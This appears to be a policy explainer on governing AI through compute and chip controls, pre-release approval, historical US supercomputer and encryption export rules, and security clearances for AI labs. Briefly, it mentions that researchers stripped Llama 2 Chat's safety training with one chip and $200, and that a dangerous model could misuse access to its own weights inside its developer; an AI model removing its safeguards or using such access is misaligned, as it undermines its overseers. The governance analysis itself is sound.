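# Restricting access to powerful computers and requiring government approval before technology is released

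## What is restricted, and why governments consider it

Governments worried about a powerful technology often turn to two kinds of rule. They may control who can buy, rent or operate computers above a certain size, or they may ban the sale of a product until a public body has examined and approved it. Both have long been used outside artificial intelligence (AI). The United States was licensing exports of supercomputers in the 1980s, and its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new medicines before sale since 1938.

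The debate on AI often confuses restricting access to powerful computers with requiring approval before release, partly because people use the word "licence" for both. A licence is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A government could require operators of large data centers to hold one, whatever their machines compute, or require developers to get one before marketing an AI model, however they made it.

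### Where each rule takes hold

A handful of firms design and manufacture AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which do the calculations for AI models. Data center operators install thousands of these chips and either use them or rent them out. A developer then trains a model on the chips, which process enormous amounts of text or other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer's staff may use the model internally before anyone outside sees it. Finally, the developer releases the model by letting customers use it on the developer's servers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

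Hardware rules cover the sale of chips, the ownership and rental of data centers, and the size of training runs. Approval rules apply later, before a model is released. A rule on sales does not cover the period in between, when a trained model could already be stolen. The model is a single computer file, and *Certified Safe* (2024) points out that anyone who steals it gets the model without paying for the training. The paper's proposal, which is based on American aircraft certification, therefore requires one approval before training and another before release.

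In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, give further reasons to start early. They argue that running one copy of a model takes so little hardware that no authority could find every copy. They add that a dangerous model could do harm inside the company that built it, where it may have access to private code and its own weights. They therefore think rules on release must be backed by rules on development. These reasons support early oversight in general, and the researchers give more specific ones for exercising it through chips.

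### Why hardware attracts regulators

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, matters because developers have reliably improved performance by using more of it. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable AI models doubled roughly every six months from 2010, a 350-millionfold increase in thirteen years. Data and algorithms matter too, but anyone can copy them once they are public. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make them governable.

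Large amounts of compute are hard to hide because they require many chips and a lot of power. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of training runs larger than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). An H100 chip performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second (FLOP/s), and the paper assumes that a developer gets 30 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a single chip would need more than ten thousand years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The 20,000-chip cluster that Amazon had recently announced would need a little over six months, and its chips would draw about 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Such a facility also needs permits and a large power connection. However, an operator could build underground, and a satellite picture of a data center does not show whether the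 machines inside are training a model or serving web pages.

A government can also withhold compute. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and while one customer is using it, another can't. Neither is true of a published algorithm, which anyone can copy and many people can use at once. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

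Inspectors can also measure compute by counting chips, since each type has a measurable speed, memory and bandwidth. Nobody can measure talent this way, because citation counts favor older researchers and differ by field. Lawmakers can therefore set a threshold, a level of compute above which a rule applies, such as the 10^26 operations in the 2023 order.

Finally, few firms make the hardware. In early 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produced. Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics processors. A government with influence over these three companies could therefore affect most of the world's supply, though competition or Chinese investment could change this.

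### The legal means of withholding

Existing law restricts access to technology in several ways. One is the export control, which prohibits sending goods, software or know-how to certain countries or persons without a licence. In October 2022, for instance, the United States prohibited selling Chinese organizations the chips most relevant to AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls.

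US law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export." For example, a chip designer in California makes a deemed export by showing controlled plans to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa.

Know-your-customer checks require a seller to establish who its customer is and, in some schemes, to report that customer. A BIS rule of November 2026 relies on such checks, requiring a licence when a supplier of AI chips knows that a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company from China or another restricted country. If the data center will not hand over information on its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knew, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote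 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that puts the set amount at about 750 H100 chips.

A security clearance is a government finding, made after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information. An engineer at a nuclear weapons laboratory needs one before she can open the design files.

A rule's effect depends heavily on whether it covers use as well as ownership. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that, before the 2026 rule, BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything, since it shipped no commodity, software or technology to the user. A ban on sales could therefore stop a buyer from acquiring chips but leave it free to rent them in a third country.

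### What hardware controls cost

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring large computers has drawbacks. A regulator needs information about what users compute, some of which is private or commercially secret. Once a government has collected that information, spies and competitors can try to steal it from the government as well.

The larger worry is that an authority able to grant or refuse compute has power over a resource on which much of the economy depends, and incumbents may try to use that power against rivals. A switch that lets a regulator disable chips remotely might also let an intruder do so. The paper's main remedy is to limit controls to industrial-scale computing and exclude consumer hardware. It estimates that data-center AI chips made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a narrow rule could leave nearly all computing unaffected.

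Thresholds also go out of date in two ways. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed threshold stops covering models with the abilities that alarmed legislators. Meanwhile, the leading developers keep using more compute, so a threshold that once covered no models begins to cover ordinary products. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the 2023 threshold. If training compute doubles every six months, it grows from that level to the threshold in about fourteen months.

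Some models fall far below the computing threshold. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations. After Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 Chat model, researchers removed the safety training with one chip and $200. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review thresholds at least once a year. Reviews help more when a threshold has become too strict than when it has become too loose, because lowering it brings in many harmless models along with the few dangerous ones. The paper suggests that such controls may influence when an ability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads.

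### Approval before release and its alternatives

Approval requires a judgment on the product itself. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define it as mandatory testing combined with a veto, meaning that the regulator requires the firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. Under a disclosure duty, the firm must hand over its results but still makes that decision itself, which is how the 2023 executive order treated safety tests. An audit has an outsider check the firm against a standard, but failing the audit does not in itself stop a sale. Liability lets injured people sue after the harm has occurred.

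Economists have a fairly settled framework for choosing between liability and rules made in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four considerations: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer. An AI catastrophe could exceed the assets of any company, which weakens liability as a deterrent, but developers also know their models better than any agency does, which weakens regulation. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) concludes that using both together is generally better than relying on one. So requiring approval may still be justified even if the courts could handle some AI harms, and liability may still be useful where approval is required.

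Supporters of a veto think it changes behavior more than a fine does. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), rich technology firms budget for fines, whereas a drug company earns nothing from a new product until the regulator approves it. Carpenter and Ezell add that a firm with more products on the way has a lasting reason to stay in good standing with its regulator. They also observe that in such a system, the experiments before a decision cost much more than the decision itself.

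Still, they doubt that drug approval would transfer easily to AI. It works for drugs because each drug is a specific molecule with a known sponsor, researchers have long experience measuring harms such as liver damage, and insurers and prescribers make it difficult to sell a medicine in secret. With AI, it is harder to define the regulated product, many parties help make and adapt it, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely the worst outcomes are. Hardware rules could fill one of these gaps. If data centers had to report very large training runs, an approver would at least learn that a new model was coming.

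### The two errors

Any approver can let through a harmful product or hold back a useful one. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, call these Type I and Type II errors. Some commentators swap the labels, so "wrongful approval" and "wrongful refusal" (which includes delay) are clearer names.

Reporters can find the victims of a wrongful approval. When some recipients of the 1976 American swine flu vaccine developed temporary paralysis, the link to the vaccine and to the officials behind it was clear. A wrongful refusal leaves people ill with a disease they already had, and no one can say which of them the drug would have cured. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, by critics of the agency, adds that wrongful approvals get corrected while wrongful refusals do not, because a drug on the market produces evidence of any harm it does, but a drug kept off the market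 produces very little evidence of its benefits.

A former FDA reviewer argued that officials respond to this imbalance in an opinion piece for the Hoover Institution at the end of Bill Clinton's presidency. In the early 1980s, his team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor accepted the data but refused to sign: "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". The reviewer got the signature from the supervisor's boss while the supervisor was on vacation. This is one man's story in a plea for reform, and it doesn't show how often that sort of caution prevails. In the exception he described, AIDS activists watched the agency closely and publicized its delays, which suggests that wrongful refusals become visible when the people waiting know who they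 are and organize.

The claim that wrongful approvals correct themselves applies less well to AI than to drugs. The FDA can take a drug off the market, and a developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

In Carpenter and Ting's model, the errors also vary with firm size. When testing is short, wrongful refusals fall mostly on small companies, for which experiments are expensive, and wrongful approvals are more likely for large ones. When testing is long, the pattern reverses.

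### Six questions for any restriction

The details of a rule largely determine which of these costs and errors it produces. Six questions bring them out:

1. What does the rule cover: a chip, a data center, a training run, a product or a person, and above what threshold?
2. Who decides, and does that body know enough to judge?
3. By when must it decide, and does silence count as consent or as refusal?
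4. What appeal does an applicant have? An appeal needs a stated standard, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody knew the standard when AI companies held back models in 2026 under de facto licensing, in which firms wait for government consent although no statute requires it.
5. How does the government find violations, and what can it do about them?
6. What does the rule cost, in money, delay and abandoned products, and who pays?

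## Supercomputers and encryption under US control, 1980s to 2000s

The United States began restricting access to supercomputers when very few existed. In August 1985 officials counted 109 American-made supercomputers in the world, excluding the Defense Department's. Sixty-five were in the United States, with 30 in private firms, 29 at government sites and six at universities. Japan was the only other country that made supercomputers. These figures come from a declassified secret paper in the U.S. Department of State's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985).

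The officials worried that supercomputers would be used for nuclear weapons design, antisubmarine warfare and missile defense research. They wanted to keep the machines from countries embargoed by CoCom, the committee through which Western governments had restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc since 1949. Stopping exports would not be enough, because citizens of those countries could also work on a supercomputer in the West and learn how to build one, or run military programs on it. Visiting scientists from embargoed countries had already spent hundreds of hours using American machines.

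In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed that neither would sell a supercomputer abroad unless the buyer barred citizens of embargoed countries from using it. Both governments kept the agreement quiet. Japan applied the same rule at home and had refused about three dozen visas by the following summer. The United States had no domestic rule, though its negotiators had told the Japanese that one was coming.

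### Soviet-bloc scholars and the university machines

The officials considered three ways to control access to private and university machines. The government could bar citizens of embargoed countries entirely, mainly by refusing visas; bar them but grant exceptions case by case; or let the managers of each computer center screen the visitors' programs and run the harmless ones for them. A complete ban would stop harmless research and might provoke retaliation against American scientists working in the Soviet bloc. Screening would give center managers a job they did not want and undermine the agreement with Japan, because the government could hardly demand that foreign buyers impose a full ban while it allowed supervised use at home.

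At their meeting on August 12, most agencies favored a ban on access to the government's own machines. The Department of Energy and the White House science office withheld agreement because they thought the case for restricting access was poorly developed. The group put off a decision on universities until a team had visited several campuses. The team's opening proposal would be a complete ban.

In March 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, announced $200 million for supercomputer centers at four universities. Its contracts barred citizens of China and the Warsaw Pact countries from using the machines. The universities refused to sign, according to *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses* (Physics Today, September 1985). They objected that the centers would do no classified work. At least 17 other supercomputers were open to academics of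 any nationality, and an Eastern European scientist was using one in Colorado to study comets.

NSF then offered a weaker clause that required the centers to follow whatever policy the government eventually adopted. San Diego accepted it, as did a consortium near Princeton, which reserved the right to withdraw. Illinois and Cornell still objected, and NSF dropped the requirement for them.

The two sides disagreed about how much harm a Soviet-bloc visitor could do. A Pentagon official told Physics Today that the Soviet bloc had no supercomputers and was trying to get them. Arthur Kusinski, a lawyer at NSF, replied that few such visitors came and fewer got time on a supercomputer, since time was scarce and every center guarded it. He also pointed out that under a rule limited to universities, a foreign scientist could still buy hours from a commercial provider such as Boeing. The Defense Department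 wanted to close that gap. In July it had announced that it would try to bar Soviet-bloc students and scholars from virtually every supercomputer in the country (Sanger, 1985, *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers*).

In autumn 1985 the White House announced that it would not restrict the publication of unclassified research done with government grants (Menn, 1985, *U.S. Reverses Policy On Research Rules*), but this left open who could use the supercomputers. In November the American Physical Society protested that limits on access would damage research and eventually "threaten the nation's technological leadership" (Physics Today, *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*). By February 1986 a Los Angeles Times editorial, *Big Brother Wins Another*, concluded that the government had "apparently won" and argued that officials who feared a particular scholar should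 refuse him a visa rather than make universities police him. Yet in April 1988 The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's Coalition Building Pays Off* reported that NSF had drafted guidelines that would let foreign scientists use the machines and had submitted them to the administration, so three years of argument had apparently not produced a settled national rule.

### The Cray that India bought for its weather service

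When a country outside the Western alliance wanted to buy an American supercomputer, the United States could set conditions on access before delivery. India wanted supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, negotiators tentatively agreed on safeguards for a $15 million machine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. India had asked for the X-MP/24, a two-processor model made by Cray Research of Minnesota, but Washington considered it too advanced. In October 1987, India agreed to buy a less advanced model. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* described this as the first American sale of such a computer to a non-Western country with close Soviet ties.

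India got the X-MP/14, which had one processor. A minister told the upper house of the Indian parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1987), that it had the same technology and identical processors as the higher-capacity model. He was defending the purchase, but if he was right, the United States was limiting how much computing India could do while giving up little secrecy about the design. India's weather center, NCMRWF, dedicated the machine on March 25, 1989, more than two years after the tentative agreement.

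The safeguards limited who could use the computer and for what purpose. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* that the United States kept the computer under direct American security until 1994. Under the agreement with Japan, a buyer also had to exclude citizens of embargoed countries. The routine probably resembled the one the State Department proposed for American university centers in 1985, with physical security for the computer and its terminals, a password for every user and separate categories of access.

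The restriction to weather work had some effect. Indian newspapers complained of "American highhandedness" when aeronautical engineers could not use the machine. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reports that officials of Cray, which had an interest in further sales, cited those complaints as proof that the safeguards worked. The complaints show that the safeguards turned away people who asked openly, but they are weaker evidence that the safeguards would have stopped someone who disguised a weapons calculation as a weather forecast.

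### A limit measured in theoretical operations

A government can guard one computer in New Delhi but not thousands, so for ordinary sales the Commerce Department relied on a performance threshold measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The figure was "theoretical" because it was calculated from the machine's design rather than measured on a real program, so a seller could work it out before shipping.

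In 1992 an exporter needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 the threshold depended on the destination country, which the government placed in one of four tiers. Exports to tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan and a few other countries, needed no licence. Tier 2, which included South America and Southeast Asia, had a threshold of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 included about fifty countries, among them China, India, Israel and Russia, that the government thought might build weapons of mass destruction or pass computers on. Sales to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, were practically impossible.

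*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, gives the following values. The values from 1996 onward are for tier 3.

| Date of change or announcement | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
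| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, thirty to sixty times the level that defined a supercomputer in 1992. The H100 chip performs about five thousand times as many operations per second as the 2002 limit, although the two measures count operations differently.

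Congress tried to slow the increases. A defense act for fiscal 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The exporter needed a licence only if Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days. To raise the notification level, the president had to justify the change to Congress and then wait six months, a long delay given that the limit was doubling every year.

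### Why the limit kept rising

Part of the pressure to raise the limit came from ordinary processors. The increase of January 2002 reportedly followed the release of Intel's Itanium chip, which ran at 6,500 MTOPS. The administration set the new limit at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the speed of a popular server with 32 Itaniums, in effect basing the threshold on a commercial product.

The other pressure came from clusters, groups of cheap computers wired together to share one calculation. *Export Controls* (2000) is a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, now called the Government Accountability Office. It found that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine sold to China or Russia was 28,000. The report includes a photograph of such a cluster at a research center in India, a tier 3 country.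 Each computer in a cluster can fall far below the limit, so exporters don't need a licence to sell it. The report concluded that the controls were ineffective.

A cluster could not fully replace a supercomputer. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that building a cluster was easier than running it. A manufacturer's supercomputer came with software to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between processors and disks, while the owner of a home-built cluster did much of this by hand. But the same officials said people in China and India had the skill to build clusters.

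Scholars had seen the problem coming. In a 1995 study for the government, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart judged that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would become too expensive and increasingly useless, as GAO (1998) summarized their work. The Clinton administration adopted that figure for civilian buyers in 1996. In a second study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, set out three conditions for controls to be effective:

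1. Some problems of great importance to national security can be solved properly only with high-performance computing.
2. Countries that worry the United States have the scientific and military ability to work on such problems.
3. High-performance computers have features that make it possible to control them.

Clusters undermined the third condition. According to the study, the second was uncertain because neither its researchers nor the government knew enough to say which countries could use the machines well.

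GAO was not persuaded that the early increases, including the one in 1996, were justified. The administration argued that buyers could get comparable computers elsewhere. But GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony on a report of September 1998, found that tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American manufacturers reported losing no sales there to foreign rivals. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) also found that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had never worked out what levels of computer performance particular countries could use for defense purposes. By 2000, GAO thought that the limit did little at any level.

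MTOPS was also a flawed measure because it ignored how fast a machine fetched data from memory and how well its processors communicated, both of which strongly affect real performance. By 2006 the government had replaced it with "weighted teraflops," a measure based on trillions of operations per second, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Like MTOPS, the new measure scores a single machine, so it does not by itself solve the problem of clusters.

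Enforcement was weak throughout. After the United States had refused several nuclear-related exports to Russia, the Russian laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb evaded the licence rules and got 16 IBM computers. The US government wanted them back, but after two years of negotiation Russia instead moved them to a commercial computing center in the same town. Inspectors were more successful in China with a Sun computer that a Hong Kong distributor had sold to a military institute without a licence in 1997, and it was returned to the United States that November. But China allowed no checks on delivered computers until 1998, and by January 2002 the Commerce Department had about 700 inspections outstanding.

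### Encryption and the licence to publish

Encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, was harder to control than supercomputers because it could be sent abroad by email. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, so in the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a weapon and put it on the Munitions List, which covers military goods that require a State Department licence to export.

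Until the end of 1996, companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys had at most 40 bits. That allows about a trillion possible keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. The government then permitted 56-bit keys for companies that promised to provide a way of recovering keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 56-bit keys took about 65,000 times as long to break.

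The rules also covered scientists who wanted to publish. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and in June 1992 submitted its source code and explanatory papers to the State Department, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. SAN (2026), a news outlet, reports that he would have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence to put the program online. He sued in February 1995.

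The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that in April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. In December she ruled that the munitions rules were an unconstitutional "prior restraint," a requirement of official permission before speaking, because they lacked adequate procedural safeguards. President Clinton had just moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, which carried fewer restrictions. In August 1997 Patel found the new rules unconstitutional too and barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use or publish his program, though she suspended the order during the appeal.

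An appeals panel agreed with her in May 1999, with one judge dissenting. Judge Fletcher wrote for the majority that the rules worked as a "prepublication licensing scheme." That September the full court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never did. In January 2000 the government loosened its rules, letting companies export encryption of any key length to most customers after a single review and easing the conditions for source code that anyone could download. The appeals court sent the case back in April. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, and in 2003 Patel held that he had no standing to challenge them.

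Bernstein got much of what he wanted without a lasting appellate ruling that the rules had been illegal. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a law blog comment published when the case ended, attributes this to a government strategy of easing the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down, and promising not to prosecute people whom the text still covered. The timing in 1996 and 2000 fits that account, but it also fits a government that was yielding to pressure from software companies and happened to be in court. The later discussion of approval laws considers how far the protection of source code extends to AI models.

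### What the controls delayed, and what they cost

The supercomputer controls probably did delay the Soviet bloc. McLoughlin and Fergusson credit CoCom with some of the "woeful state" of Soviet-bloc technology revealed after 1989. A planned economy could have caused much of that backwardness by itself, so the share due to export controls is unknown. Denying a country supercomputers has a limited effect on its ability to build a first atomic bomb. American scientists designed theirs with slide rules, and simulating a nuclear explosion requires secret data from real tests. Supercomputers matter most to a country that has already tested weapons and wants to refine them with fewer tests or hide its progress.

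In India, the controls delayed one weather computer, a Cray, by a few years and encouraged the country to build its own alternatives. By 1994 the National Aerospace Laboratory in Bangalore was offering a parallel machine, Flosolver, as a standby for the Cray. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) reported its designer's claim that it provided the same computing power for 5 million rupees, against 200 million for the Cray. He was selling the machine, so he had an interest in the comparison, and part of the difference reflects seven years of falling electronics prices.

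Estimates of lost sales deserve some suspicion because most come from people who opposed the rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Opposes Restrictions of Scientific Information* cites a National Academy of Sciences report that estimated losses of $9 billion and 188,000 jobs a year. That estimate covered the Reagan administration's technology and information restrictions as a whole, of which the supercomputer rules were a small part, and Harvard was campaigning against the restrictions at the time. Manufacturers, however, told GAO in 1998 that they had lost no tier 3 sales to foreign competitors. China bought $780 million of American computers and components in 2004, about 3 percent of American exports of such goods. The industry's better argument was that foreign rivals who won these sales would spend the profits on research and might eventually overtake American firms.

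RSA Data Security and others told the appeals court in 1997 that encryption controls weakened computer security in the United States and encouraged programmers to build good encryption software abroad. The digital-rights group EFF includes the brief in its list of case documents. RSA sold encryption, so it stood to gain from winning. But the claim is plausible, because a company that wants to ship one version of a program worldwide has a reason to give its American customers the weak keys too. The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in everyday products, but they could do much less to limit knowledge of how it works, which mathematicians anywhere could develop themselves.

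The government raised the supercomputer limits because hardware had surpassed them and because the end of the Cold War had left CoCom's members without a common enemy. It relaxed the encryption rules under pressure from courts and companies.

### What carries over to AI chips

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's third condition is that the machines have features that make control possible. AI chips meet it, as with supercomputers in 1985, because few companies make them and the largest users keep them in big installations. The agreement with Japan shows that having few makers helps control if their governments cooperate, but also that this cooperation is fragile. When the United States raised the limit under the agreement to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993 without Japan's consent, Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, gives its members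 no veto and lets one member sell what another has refused to sell.

A ban on sales does not stop people from using a computer remotely or renting time on it. In 1985, officials also tried to prevent this by writing conditions on access into every export. American rules on AI chips did not address the problem until 2026.

There are far more chips to track today, though, than there were supercomputers. In 1985 an official could list every supercomputer in the country. The Amazon cluster in Sastry and colleagues' example alone has 20,000 chips, and a smuggler needs to divert only a small part of a shipment. On-site guards like those who watched India's Cray could cover a few large data centers but could not follow individual chips.

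Clustering is a harder problem for controls on AI chips than it was for controls on supercomputers, because developers already run AI chips by the thousand. A buyer can get around a limit on the speed of one chip by using more chips that fall just below it. This takes more electricity, and it is harder to make the chips work together, a problem that Los Alamos described in 2000. A limit on the whole data center would catch such a cluster if the regulator knew it was there.

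The MTOPS limit became absurd because it began to cover office servers and then desktops. A rule limited to data-center chips, as Sastry and colleagues propose, would probably take longer to affect consumer machines. But a trained model can be copied, which makes it more like the Snuffle encryption code than a Cray supercomputer. Once its developer publishes the weights, controlling chips affects only who can run the model at scale or train the next one.

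## Proposals to reserve advanced AI work for people with security clearances

Controls on chips cannot stop a trained model from spreading, so some proposals would limit who has access to it. In 1985 American officials wanted to keep Soviet-bloc scholars away from supercomputers because of their nationality. The AI proposals would instead exclude anyone the government has not vetted, which would still keep out most foreigners because American clearances generally go only to citizens.

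The best-known proposals would protect particular buildings, model weight files or research findings. None would reserve AI chips or data centers in general for cleared staff.

### What each proposal would restrict

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most sweeping proposal. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in his online series *Situational Awareness*, describes what it would take to stop China from stealing the most advanced American AI. The data centers that train models and those that run the finished models would have no connection to outside networks. They would be as secure as military bases, with fortifications, an on-site response team and cleared staff. All researchers would need security clearances and would work in a SCIF, a sealed facility for highly classified material. They would also accept constant monitoring, integrity tests and less freedom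 to leave.

In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of advanced AI work between late 2026 and 2028. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and AI companies might work for the government much as Boeing does for the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as descriptive rather than normative, but he also recommends the project, calling it the only sane option. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with over 100 specialists, reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

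Aschenbrenner's guarded data centers come closest to limiting access to hardware. An engineer without a clearance could not enter one but could still buy the same chips or rent them elsewhere.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, focuses on the file of weights and defines five security levels by the attacker a developer wants to keep out. They range from SL1, which stops amateur hackers, to SL5, which is for the most capable state espionage agencies. These agencies may have more than 1,000 staff and spend years on one operation, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). RAND advised developers to start by reducing the number of people authorized to access weights and setting up programs to catch disloyal insiders.

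In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach from weights to developers' methods. It lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain those methods and again defines five levels of protection. The third level adds formal classification of information inside the company. The top two could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. The researchers leave each organization to decide which of its methods warrant this protection.

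In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a scheme that would let government agencies classify sensitive AI research, including work done in universities and companies. Scientists could publish classified work only after the government declassified it. The scheme would cover research findings but not hardware or buildings. Mark and Scher use it mainly to work out what American courts would allow, and they do not specifically endorse making it a priority.

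### How a person gets a clearance

A government agency or a contractor with classified work must sponsor each applicant for a clearance, and the applicant's job must require one. Investigators then check her criminal and financial records and may interview friends and relatives. Some jobs also require a polygraph test. An adjudicator weighs the results and decides whether she is eligible. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency makes 85 percent of these decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

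A person with a clearance may see particular classified information only if her job requires it, a condition called "need to know," and she must handle it in an approved facility. Her employer also needs a facility clearance, which involves a check for foreign ownership and influence. DCSA aims to complete 90 percent of these company checks within 14 days and the rest within 30. An AI company with large foreign investors might have to limit their influence before it could start work.

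Vetting the individual takes much longer. In figures DCSA presented in 2026, an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days on average: 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A Secret clearance, the level below, took 197 days. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, warns against comparing these figures with older ones, which often covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases. Measured the older way, vetting for high-risk positions across the government, including those that need Top Secret clearance, took about 148 days on average in early 2026. The target is 75 days, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform.

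All these figures are uncertain. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found significant problems with the reliability of the government's clearance data. The Performance Accountability Council's publications also give different totals for DCSA's pending investigations in the same quarter. The main report gives 121,000, while *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives over 152,000. The two totals may cover different kinds of case.

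The supplement estimates that about 80 percent of new workers start before the final decision, on a preliminary determination based on fingerprints and a few quick checks, though only about half of agencies supplied data. The preliminary determination takes about 24 days for high-risk jobs. A similar process would let a laboratory put new researchers to work sooner, but so brief a check would hardly be enough for a rule meant to keep spies away from model weights.

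The security clearance system is very large compared with the AI industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* gives an official count of 4,249,053 cleared people in fiscal 2015, including 1.36 million at Top Secret. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported a total of just over 4 million a year later. According to ClearanceJobs, the government has published no such data for any year after 2019. In 2026, about 984,000 contractor employees were enrolled in continuous vetting, the automated checks that follow a clearance. DCSA put them at roughly a quarter of its enrollment, which implies total enrollment near 4 million.

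### What the nuclear precedents restricted

The closest model for classifying AI research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created a category called "restricted data," which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of their special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is "born secret," meaning that it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works at a university and has never taken government money. In 1954 Congress loosened the rules so that private industry could develop nuclear power, and recognized in the revised act that a "free interchange of ideas and criticism" is essential to scientific progress.

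In 1940, before the law required secrecy in nuclear physics, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Situational Awareness treats this as the mistake that doomed the German bomb. A history that Mark and Scher quote says only that the German program might have gone very differently. This is good evidence that withholding a single result can matter. But Fermi withheld his voluntarily, within a small community of physicists and without a clearance system, so the episode is weaker evidence for vetting thousands of people.

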